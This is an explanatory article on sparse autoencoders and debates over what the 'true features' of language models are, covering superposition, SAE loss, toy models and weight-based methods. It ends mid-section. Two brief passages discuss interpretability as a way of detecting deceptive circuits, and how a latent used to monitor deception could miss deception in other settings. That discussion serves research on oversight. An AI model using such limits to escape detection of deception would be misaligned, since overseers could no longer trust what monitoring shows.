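# Sparse autoencoders and the question of what "true features" are in language models

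## What a sparse autoencoder does and where the phrase "true features" comes from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into simpler components. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a trained network computes its outputs. The SAE learns many components, without labels, from millions or billions of samples of the model's activity, and needs only a few of them to rebuild any one sample. Researchers hope that each component will match something the model represents, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. They often judge an SAE by whether it recovers the model's "true features", although that phrase has no agreed definition.

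### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in experiments, the list has 512 entries. Just as two numbers specify a vector, or arrow, from the centre of a sheet of paper to a point on it, 512 numbers specify a vector in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in this space is a vector of length one. To find how far an activation points along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The result is called their dot product.

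Most SAE work takes activations from either the hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, where each number is the output of a single neuron, or the residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to. Some MLP neurons can be interpreted individually, but others, usually called "polysemantic", respond to things with no visible connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites an earlier example from the vision model Inception v1, a neuron that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

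The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, which need not line up with single neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version in which each feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. (A feature here is roughly a property of the input; the paper tried three working definitions without settling firmly on any.) The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". There is also an engineering reason to expect features to be directions, which is that a layer begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs and so can pick out a direction in a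 single step. A property may still be a very complicated function of the text, because the hypothesis only requires the last step, from properties to activation, to be a sum.

A plane has room for at most two directions at right angles to each other, and a 512-dimensional space for at most 512. A model can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. For example, three features could be represented by clock hands of length one pointing at 3, 11 and 7. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 is a rounded √3/2, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and a simple filter can set them to zero without losing anything. When two are present at once, each lowers the other's reading. Superposition therefore works well only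 if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so many more features can fit in a space with more dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks that had two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were often present, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

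Superposition became the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several. But training can also favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron and four features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. More recent work questions whether most neurons are polysemantic at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied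 a related model and found that most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects. If these findings are correct, the case for training SAEs on MLP neurons is weaker than it seemed in 2023. They bear less directly on the residual stream, where the individual coordinates are not neurons and there is no particular reason to expect them to mean anything.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

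An SAE has two halves with a long list of numbers between them. Each number in that list belongs to one unit, called a latent, and there are usually many more latents than numbers in the activation.

The first half is the encoder. For each latent it takes the dot product of the activation with a learned list of weights, adds a learned constant, and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the sparse code, in which most latents sit at zero. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction per latent. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its latent and adds everything up, together with a fixed offset **b**:

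x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, the f's are the strengths in the code and the d's are the directions. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the code. The number λ sets how heavily this penalty counts against the reconstruction error.

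In this example, an SAE has three latents whose directions are the three clock hands. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and all constants are zero. The activation to encode is (2, 0).

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (2, 0) | After ReLU | Contribution to x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

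The code is (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction is exact, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild the vector exactly, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, but its loss would be 0.5. With more directions than dimensions, there are always many codes for the same activation, and the penalty selects among them. An L1 penalty also pulls every strength a little below its proper value. If latent 1 were 1.95 instead of 2, for example, the loss would fall slightly, to 0.1975.

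Now suppose the first two features are present together, with strengths 2 and 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87), the three dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The SAE has missed the second feature and underestimated the first, even though its dictionary is perfect. The overlaps between features are far smaller in a real model than in a plane, but there are also far more features.

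Two numbers summarise how an SAE performs on these terms. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average activation.

Much of the later engineering concerns how to keep the code sparse. The ReLU SAE is the design just described, with its L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty and L0 is k. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per token over a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any strength below it to zero. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which trains a nested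 series of dictionaries. The first few latents must rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full set. This pushes general concepts into the earlier latents.

### From toy models to production models

In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave an account of superposition that made an old mathematical problem newly relevant. If activations are sums of a few directions from a large unknown set, then finding that set is dictionary learning, and mathematicians already had methods for it. A group at the company Conjecture tried one of the simplest methods, an autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty, on artificial data. They built the data from known features so they could check whether the autoencoder recovered them, and described the test in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with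 sparse autoencoders*.

In the autumn of 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to real language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, training them mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To score a latent, they had a language model describe it from example texts, used the description to predict where the latent would fire on other texts, and compared the prediction with where it actually fired. In the early layers, SAE latents scored well above neurons, random directions and the output of older statistical methods, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the last layer.

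A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active, and no single neuron responded to Arabic script in a comparable way. A human rater scored how well an explanation fitted each latent or neuron, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not even form a hypothesis.

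In 2024 researchers applied the method to production models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the TopK design for language models and trained a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% of which were dead. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even with 16 million latents, the SAE was leaving out a good deal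 that GPT-4 uses.

### "True features" in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Cunningham and colleagues had already assumed that activations are sums of unknown vectors, which they called "ground truth network features". The phrase "true features" comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, where Bricken and colleagues used it more tentatively to explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad one. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary had no size limit. The paper calls these the "true features", in quotation marks. A dictionary of limited size would represent the same features with fewer, broader latents.

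Elsewhere in the paper, Bricken and colleagues seem to use "true features" differently, to mean features that belong to the model and would be there whether or not anyone had trained an SAE. They studied a one-layer model partly because a small model probably has fewer "true features" than a large one. When latents from two separately trained models fail to match, they suggest that the models may have learned different "true features". Consistent with this usage, they avoided more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that these might extract features from the activations that the model itself can't access.

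So the phrase already covered at least two ideas, the end point of a procedure and the contents of a model, and the conjecture was that they coincide. The paper was agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It did report that similar latents turned up in both of its models, and took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond any one model. It also allowed that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. Later writers have often dropped this caution. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, note that nobody has ground-truth knowledge of the "true features" in a language model, but they also write that SAEs always have fewer latents than the model has true features, which assumes that the number of true features is well defined.

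### The missing answer key

The loss has a term for reconstruction and a term for sparsity, but no term for whether the latents match the features that made the activation. In the clock-face example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) was made from two features with strengths 2 and 1. A code with those two features at those strengths has a sparsity penalty of 0.3. If we add a fourth latent with direction (0.87, 0.5), which points at 2 on the clock, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength 1.73, for a penalty of 0.17. This latent corresponds to neither feature, but it gives a perfect reconstruction with a lower L0 and a lower loss.

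This holds in general because a vector's length is the shortest total distance by which any set of steps can reach its tip, so a latent that points straight at an activation always rebuilds it with the smallest sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely in every direction, and would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". This is a problem for the 2023 conjecture, which defined the true features as those an unlimited dictionary would return. Something other than the loss has to rule out the useless dictionary. In practice, limiting the dictionary's size partly does this, since a finite dictionary can't give every activation its own latent, but the result then depends on the size someone chose.

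Machine learning results are usually checked against known answers. This is possible for SAEs trained on artificial data, as the Conjecture group showed, but not for those trained on a real language model, because no list of the model's features exists. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a known structure as a separate goal from the one pursued in training. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found none satisfactory. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on a mix of reading examples by eye, counting how often latents fired, checking the reconstruction error and testing on toy data. Templeton and colleagues, who used a far larger model, still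 had no gold-standard measure and used the training loss as a stand-in.

The right answer therefore depends on what one means by a true feature, and there are four main views. Some researchers mean one of the hidden directions whose sparse sums make up the model's activations. Others mean a unit the network computes with, which excludes any direction that plays no part in producing the output, however well it describes the data. More sceptical researchers hold that no set of features is the right one, and that a dictionary is a description people choose for a purpose and should judge by how well it serves that purpose. Much day-to-day work proceeds as if a true feature were whatever passes an agreed set of tests.

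## The view that true features are hidden directions in the activations

Many researchers who ask whether an SAE has found the true features assume that the features were there before the SAE. On this view, a model has a fixed list of directions, and each activation is a sum of a few of them:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each f is one of the model's feature directions, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current token. (In the SAE's formula, f was the strength of a latent.) Most of the a's are zero on any given token, and the number of features, n, can be far larger than the number of dimensions. The SAE receives only x. It succeeds if its decoder directions match the f's, in any order, and the strength of each latent follows the matching a.

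On this view, an SAE is like a microscope: the structure it is used to study exists independently of it, and the instrument can introduce errors. A layer contains a definite number of features, even if nobody can find out what that number is. If two SAEs learn different dictionaries from the same layer, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. A latent can also be wrong even if it lowers the loss, like the one pointing at 2 on the clock.

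### The case for hidden directions

One reason to expect features to be directions is that a layer can pick out a direction in a single step. Elhage and colleagues give two more reasons. First, a neuron whose weights act as a template gives a larger output the better its input matches the template, so simple computations naturally produce quantities that vary in strength along a direction. Second, directions help a network to generalise. If French text always adds the same vector to the activation, weights that respond to this vector will also work on kinds of French text that were absent from training.

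Elhage and colleagues also conjecture that a trained network is "noisily simulating" a much larger and sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron. The real network would represent these features in fewer neurons through superposition. If this is right, the f's correspond to the neurons of the larger network, and it makes sense to ask whether an SAE has recovered them.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, shows that this kind of recovery is possible in principle. If a list has n entries and at most k of them are nonzero, someone who knows the directions can recover the list from a number of measurements roughly proportional to k log(n/k). With 50 active features out of 100,000, k log(n/k) is about 380 (using natural logarithms), so an activation with a few thousand entries could plausibly hold enough information. An SAE must also learn the directions, which is harder,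 and further theorems are needed to establish when only one set of directions fits the data.

The best early evidence from a real language model came from Bricken and colleagues. They trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting weights, then trained an SAE on each. They matched every latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Since both models had learned from the same text, the shared latents might have reflected the text rather than the models. To check this, the group randomly shuffled the trained model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, and the group could not make much sense of the others. So a good part of the structure seems to come from what the model learned.

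The latents also affected the model's output in sensible ways, even though SAE training does not use that output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the contribution of the Arabic-script latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The activations of the Arabic latents from the two models had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the output had a correlation of only 0.23, which the group attributed to interference from other features.

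Polysemantic neurons, which prompted this line of work, are weaker evidence. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for a neuron to respond to several things. The features may be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons, the network may store them non-linearly, or it may compose its representations without having features at all.

### Three definitions from *Toy Models of Superposition*

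The formula does not specify what kind of thing gets a direction. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The broadest allows any function of the input, including "cat" and "car" but also "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. It also doesn't explain why the same features keep appearing in different models. Another definition requires a feature to be a concept that humans understand. This seems too narrow, because AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described.

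"Toy Models of Superposition" mostly treats a feature as a property of the input to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear across vision models above a certain size. Some properties have been seen only in polysemantic neurons, and the hope is that a larger network would give each of them its own neuron. This definition would include structure that AlphaFold has found but people don't yet understand, and would presumably exclude "cat plus car".

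Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular" and explain in a footnote why it is tricky. Each feature should get its own neuron in a large enough network, but a network of any given size may still have many features in superposition. So there may be no network, however large, whose neurons represent the full list of features. The definition works for curve detectors, which researchers have already found, but helps little with the far more common features that they only suspect exist or see in superposition.

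It also shifts attention from the model being studied to a larger one that may not exist. A small model might have one direction for dogs where a large one has a neuron for each breed. It is then unclear whether the small model's true feature is "dog" or the individual breeds, which it doesn't distinguish.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network that Li and colleagues trained on moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found that directions were poor indicators of whether a square held a black or a white piece. Nanda then found that directions worked well for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Someone who believes in hidden directions can count this as a success, since looking for directions led to a better description of the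 network. But the hypothesis is only really tested when someone names the features in advance, because otherwise every failure could be blamed on having chosen the wrong ones.

### Till's three conditions

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) noted that no definition was universally accepted and offered a rough but more explicit one. A true feature is a direction in a hidden layer that encodes one reasonably monosemantic quantity, such as the model's confidence that some concept is present. It plays a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the output in a reasonably understandable way, and it is in its "most atomic form".

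Requiring a feature to be one quantity along one direction excludes most polysemantic neurons, as well as anything a model stores along a curve or across several dimensions. But it can be hard to tell whether a latent encodes one quantity. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The next dictionary had three base64 latents. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The original latent had seemed to have one meaning, but compared with these three it looks like a mixture.

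The causal condition excludes directions that describe the text but don't affect what the model does. An SAE could easily learn such directions, because it is trained on activations without regard to how later layers use them. But a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, which is presumably why Till requires the change to be understandable. The test then depends partly on who is interpreting the change. The formula has no causal condition, so it would still hold if half of the f's had no effect on the rest of the network.

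Atomicity is meant to exclude sums of features, and it is the vaguest of the conditions. Till says only that a combination of two true features is "not necessarily" a true feature. A rule that no true feature can be a combination of other true features would be too strict, because when there are more directions than dimensions, some of them are always combinations of others. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, each corner points in the same direction as the sum of its two neighbours. All five corners were real features, because the experimenters had put them there, yet this rule would exclude all five. So geometry alone can't tell us which directions are atomic.

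This vagueness lets researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and wider dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics. One dictionary had over a hundred latents for "the" in various contexts. Their conjecture about an unlimited dictionary implies that the true features are at least this specific. Till thinks the true features are more like "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and that the narrow latents are sums of these, which SAEs learn because the parts often occur together. If Till is right, wider dictionaries can move away from the true features, whereas on the first account they get closer. The accounts also imply very different numbers of features. With 20 common words and 100 contexts, a model has 120 features if it stores words and contexts separately,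 and 2,000 if it stores every pair.

Till suggested testing whether the direction for "the" in mathematics is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose. If it isn't, that would count heavily against his account. If it is, a dictionary of parts and a dictionary of pairs can both rebuild the activation. The dictionary of pairs is sparser, because it needs one active latent instead of two, but the dictionary of parts is shorter. The latents' effects on the output may not show which dictionary contains the true features either. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for "the" in machine-learning text makes next words such as "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. In a one-layer model the effects of latents roughly add up, so separate latents for "the" and for machine learning could together have much the same effect.

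### The strong feature hypothesis

Till's definition specifies what a true feature would be, but not how much of a model consists of true features. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) addresses that question. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks use directions for many of their features, from a strong version, in which they use directions for practically all of them. He combines the strong version with the assumption that people can understand each direction's meaning by looking at it alone. This combination is the strong feature hypothesis, and it implies that a long enough list of directions would completely describe what a model computes. Smith thinks the evidence for the weak version is good and that the strong feature hypothesis is probably false.

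Some of Smith's objections concern what the directions mean more than whether they exist. For example, it is unclear whether "dog" is one simple concept or a bundle of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". A defender can reply that this is a fact about the network, which either has a direction for greyhounds or doesn't. That seems right, but it means we can't judge a latent by how natural its concept seems to us. Smith also points out that a network might keep count of how many times it has repeated a step. The count could have its own direction and still match nothing in the text, so anyone reading the examples on which it fires would probably dismiss it as noise. He isn't sure that language models contain such features, but sees no reason why they shouldn't. If they do, the usual way of grading latents, by reading examples, would reject some true features.

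Another of his examples is a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with too many latents might instead learn the nine combinations of colour and shape. This is a good reason not to expect an SAE with more latents to be better. But the example assumes that the six directions are the true features, so it is not evidence against hidden directions.

The example does show a real difficulty with sums, however. A red triangle and a blue square have the sum red + triangle + blue + square, which is also the sum for a blue triangle and a red square. Within one activation, the two scenes therefore look the same if there are only six directions for the individual colors and shapes. Nine directions for the combinations would distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues mention this "binding problem" in a footnote and set it aside. *Relational Composition in Neural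 Networks* (2024) calls the plain sum a "bag of features" and asks whether networks have more structure than that, given that most computer programs do. A language model could avoid the problem by storing the two objects at different tokens. If it has to store both in one activation, it needs either directions for the combinations, which makes its features less atomic, or some structure that the formula leaves out.

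Smith's most serious objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. A chess player may follow the rule for moving a knight because many small habits together produce that behavior, with no single part that represents the rule. Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses a move because the search found better results for it, the reasons for that choice may not be explicitly represented anywhere in the system.

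AlphaZero is a limited precedent, because its search is a separate procedure that calls on the network, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search in a language model's weights. The knight example is harder to dismiss. A defender could reply that the formula only concerns activations, and that a rule can be stored in the weights that turn one activation into the next. In that case, every activation could be a perfect sparse sum and the list of f's would still leave out some of what the model has learned. The objection is compatible with the microscope picture, but it refutes the idea that a complete dictionary would fully describe the model.

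In a comment under the essay, Smith makes a more testable point. If there is one true set of directions, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should settle on it, perhaps with a visible jump as its settings vary. He knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. This counts against the strong hypothesis, but how much depends on how good SAEs are, since a poor SAE would also fail to settle on one set. In a later note on the essay, Smith judged that his general argument had been correct and had anticipated that SAE research would move away from the strong hypothesis.

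### The strong claim as a working assumption

One reply is that the strong claim can guide research without being literally true. Smith accepts that a wrong model can be a useful place to start. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis "remarkably useful" and derives mathematical bounds on storage from it. The assumption has also led to at least one good prediction. The theory of superposition implied that something like an SAE should find interpretable directions in language models, and SAEs did, which Smith himself regards as very good science.

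Whether this reply is good enough depends on how researchers use the assumption. Finding one example of a worrying concept inside a model requires only that some concepts are directions. More ambitiously, Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing every feature would let researchers show that a model has no circuits of certain kinds, such as ones for deliberately deceiving people. That requires the strong claim to be true, or very nearly true. If a model's tendency to deceive were spread across many small habits, like the rule for the knight, researchers could check every entry in the dictionary and still miss it.

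The strong claim affects how people interpret their results even when they treat it only as a working assumption. If a model can recall facts for which its SAE has no latent, they may conclude that the SAE is too small. Smith points out that this only follows if a model must have a direction for everything it knows. Otherwise, some of the missing knowledge may not be represented as directions, and a larger dictionary won't find it.

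### What success on toy data assumed

Much of the early confidence in this view came from artificial data. The Conjecture group generated random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added a few of them together to make each activation. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, even when it had several times more latents than there were features. This surprised the group, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. Bricken and colleagues later wrote that toy models with known answers had been "crucial to our early progress".

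The result showed that a simple method could solve a problem that looked very hard. But the group had generated every activation from the formula at the start of this section, so there was a definite list of directions to find. The experiment shows that an SAE can recover such a list when one exists, but it doesn't show whether a language model has one.

Part of what Elhage and colleagues found was also built into their experiment. Their toy network computed its hidden layer as h = Wx, where x is the list of feature strengths, so the hidden layer had to be a sum of directions. The loss measured the error on each entry of x, so the experimenters had also chosen the features in advance. Superposition was a discovery about these networks, because training determined how many features they kept and at what angles. Elhage and colleagues reasonably call superposition the "ground truth" of their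 toy model, but they also say that it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

The Conjecture group then tried their SAEs on a small language model. They had no known features to check the results against, so they relied on indirect signs that had tracked success on the toy data, such as how many latents never fired. The results differed enough from those on the toy data that the group did not claim to have found the model's features. They planned to change the toy data until it behaved more like the language model's data.

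## The view that true features are the units the network computes with

The Conjecture group built its toy activations only from a list of features, whereas a language model's activations depend on both its weights and the text it is processing. An SAE may therefore learn patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation. For this reason, some researchers count a direction as a true feature only if later parts of the network use it. In a comment under *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith defined a feature as a direction "with a specific function in the model". Till also had a causal condition, but on this view it is the main requirement, so a direction that describes the activations well but has no function in the model isn't a feature.

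### Features of the model and features of the data

In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim turned this idea into a criterion: true features should be a property of the model's weights, so that someone could recognise them without the full dataset. Toy models meet this criterion, since anyone who plots the weights of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained can see the pentagon the features form. For SAEs, Heimersheim proposes giving someone five latents and five invented directions with similar properties, and testing whether they can pick out the real latents by studying the model and trying single prompts.

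Heimersheim gives the example of a model whose training text left out Wikipedia. If researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia, he expects it to learn latents for things like Wikipedia's citation format or neutral style. These concepts were absent from the model's training text, and the model has no directions dedicated to them. The SAE learns the latents only because they help compress this particular set of activations. Training the SAE on the model's own training text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it. Heimersheim doesn't mind the opposite error, where an SAE misses a feature because the SAE's training text lacked the concept.

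His other example shows why the difference could matter for safety. Suppose an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk has a latent that fires on strategic deception. The model may instead have a broader feature for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games may happen to cluster in one direction. Someone monitoring that latent would then miss deception in other settings, even if it came from the same broader feature.

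It isn't obvious that a real network has special directions. Heimersheim hopes it does, based on toy models that compute with features in superposition. Overlapping features add small errors to one another, and these models suppress the errors, so a push along a feature direction should affect the output differently from a push along an arbitrary one. He cites 2024 experiments by Gurnee and by Lindsey, which suggest that SAE latents do have unusual effects, but that SAE reconstruction errors do too. Since those errors are what the SAE failed to capture, an unusual effect isn't enough to identify a true feature.

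Apollo Research's January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods which split up a layer's activations without using information about the rest of the network will probably find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". The network computes activations by applying its weights to text, so regularities in the text can carry over into the activations. For example, recipes and chess commentaries use different words, so their activations will tend to form separate groups under almost any weights. An SAE can lower its loss by giving each group a latent, whether or not any later layer responds to the difference.

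An SAE can also miss a direction that the network relies on. Suppose one direction usually has a strength of 10 and another a strength of 0.1. Leaving out the first adds 100 to the squared error, but leaving out the second adds only 0.01, so including the second barely reduces the training error. The model's answer could still depend mainly on the second direction if a later layer multiplies it by a very large weight.

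The directions a network reads also need not add up to the activation. Suppose a model represents Paris by adding a direction for "French" to a direction for "capital city". One later circuit reads the "French" direction to predict the language of a quotation, and another reads the combined direction to recall the Eiffel Tower. The network uses all three directions, but their sum would count "French" and "capital city" twice. So a complete list of the units the network computes with may not fit the formula behind the hidden-directions view, in which each activation is a sum of features.

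In the comments under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader objected that some structure is visible in the activations alone. For example, activations for combinations of three colours and three shapes form a regular pattern that reveals the six parts. According to the reply, finding this pattern doesn't show whether the model uses the parts or the nine combinations. The reply also acknowledged that the post had no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes "may". The argument shows that features found in activations can differ from the units the model computes with, but not how often they do. Using the regularities in text helps a model predict it, so the two probably overlap a lot.

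### Describing a latent by its weights

Researchers can look for a latent's function directly in the weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each latent as a pair of directions. Its encoder weights determine what it reads from the residual stream, and its decoder direction determines what it writes back. They compare the encoder weights with the vectors the model uses for input tokens to find which words are likely to activate the latent. They then compare the decoder direction with the vectors that turn the final activation into predictions, which shows the next words the latent makes more likely. One latent in Gemma-2-9B favours "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

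A latent can also influence attention, the mechanism by which the model moves information between tokens. It may change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how strongly later tokens attend to that token. Liu and Deng measure both effects with the weights of the next attention layer. Such a latent could have a precise function that isn't tied to any word, and someone who read only the texts on which it fires could easily miss that function.

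Liu and Deng counted a latent as tied to words if the ten tokens it favoured most had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its effect fell mainly on a few tokens. On average, about 24% of latents per layer met these criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through each model. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it changed little when they moved the thresholds. In Llama-3.1-8B, early latents mostly recognised input words, and late latents mostly predicted output words.

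They also checked the effects by ablation, which means switching off a component to see how the model's output changes. They paired each latent that had passed with one of matched size that had not. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, switching off the one that had passed had the larger effect on the predicted word. This is good evidence that the weights reveal real effects, but it doesn't settle Heimersheim's test, because both latents in each pair came from the SAE. An invented direction that pointed towards the output vectors for "ice" and "freezer" would also raise the scores of those words, even if no part of the model ever wrote along it.

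### Splitting the parameters

Another approach, called parameter decomposition, splits up the weights instead of the activations. A layer's weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₘvₘᵀ

Each part measures how far its input points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another direction, u. The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few needed to reproduce the layer's behaviour on any given input. In Heimersheim's Wikipedia example, an SAE can add a latent for neutral style, but a parameter decomposition can only divide up the existing weights.

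The result still depends partly on the data. The matrix that leaves every point in a plane where it is can be split into a horizontal part and a vertical part, or equally well into parts for any other two perpendicular directions. The method uses the split that needs the fewest active parts on the training text. Someone also has to run the model on text to learn what a part means, for example that a certain v responds to capital cities.

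Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reports that VPD, a method of this kind from Goodfire, found fewer active parts in MLP layers than there were neurons. If those layers held many more features than neurons, we might expect VPD to find more active parts than neurons. The result suggests that the layers don't hold that many features, but VPD would also produce a low count if it missed some of the parts.

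### Putting the reconstruction back

Researchers can also test a whole SAE, more crudely, by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, running the rest of the model as usual, and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. If performance drops sharply, the SAE has left out or distorted something that later layers use.

The results depend heavily on the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ran this test on Llama-3-8B, whose normal loss on their measure was 5.29 bits per token. Using the reconstruction at layer 4 raised the loss to 15.72 bits, close to the 16.97 bits of random guessing, while using it at layer 30 raised the loss only to 6.21. In one prompt, no musician is completely silent on stage, and Mira is a violinist and so a musician. The model normally continued "Mira is not completely" with "silent", which is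 correct. With the reconstruction at layer 12 it predicted an exclamation mark, but at layer 24 it again predicted "silent".

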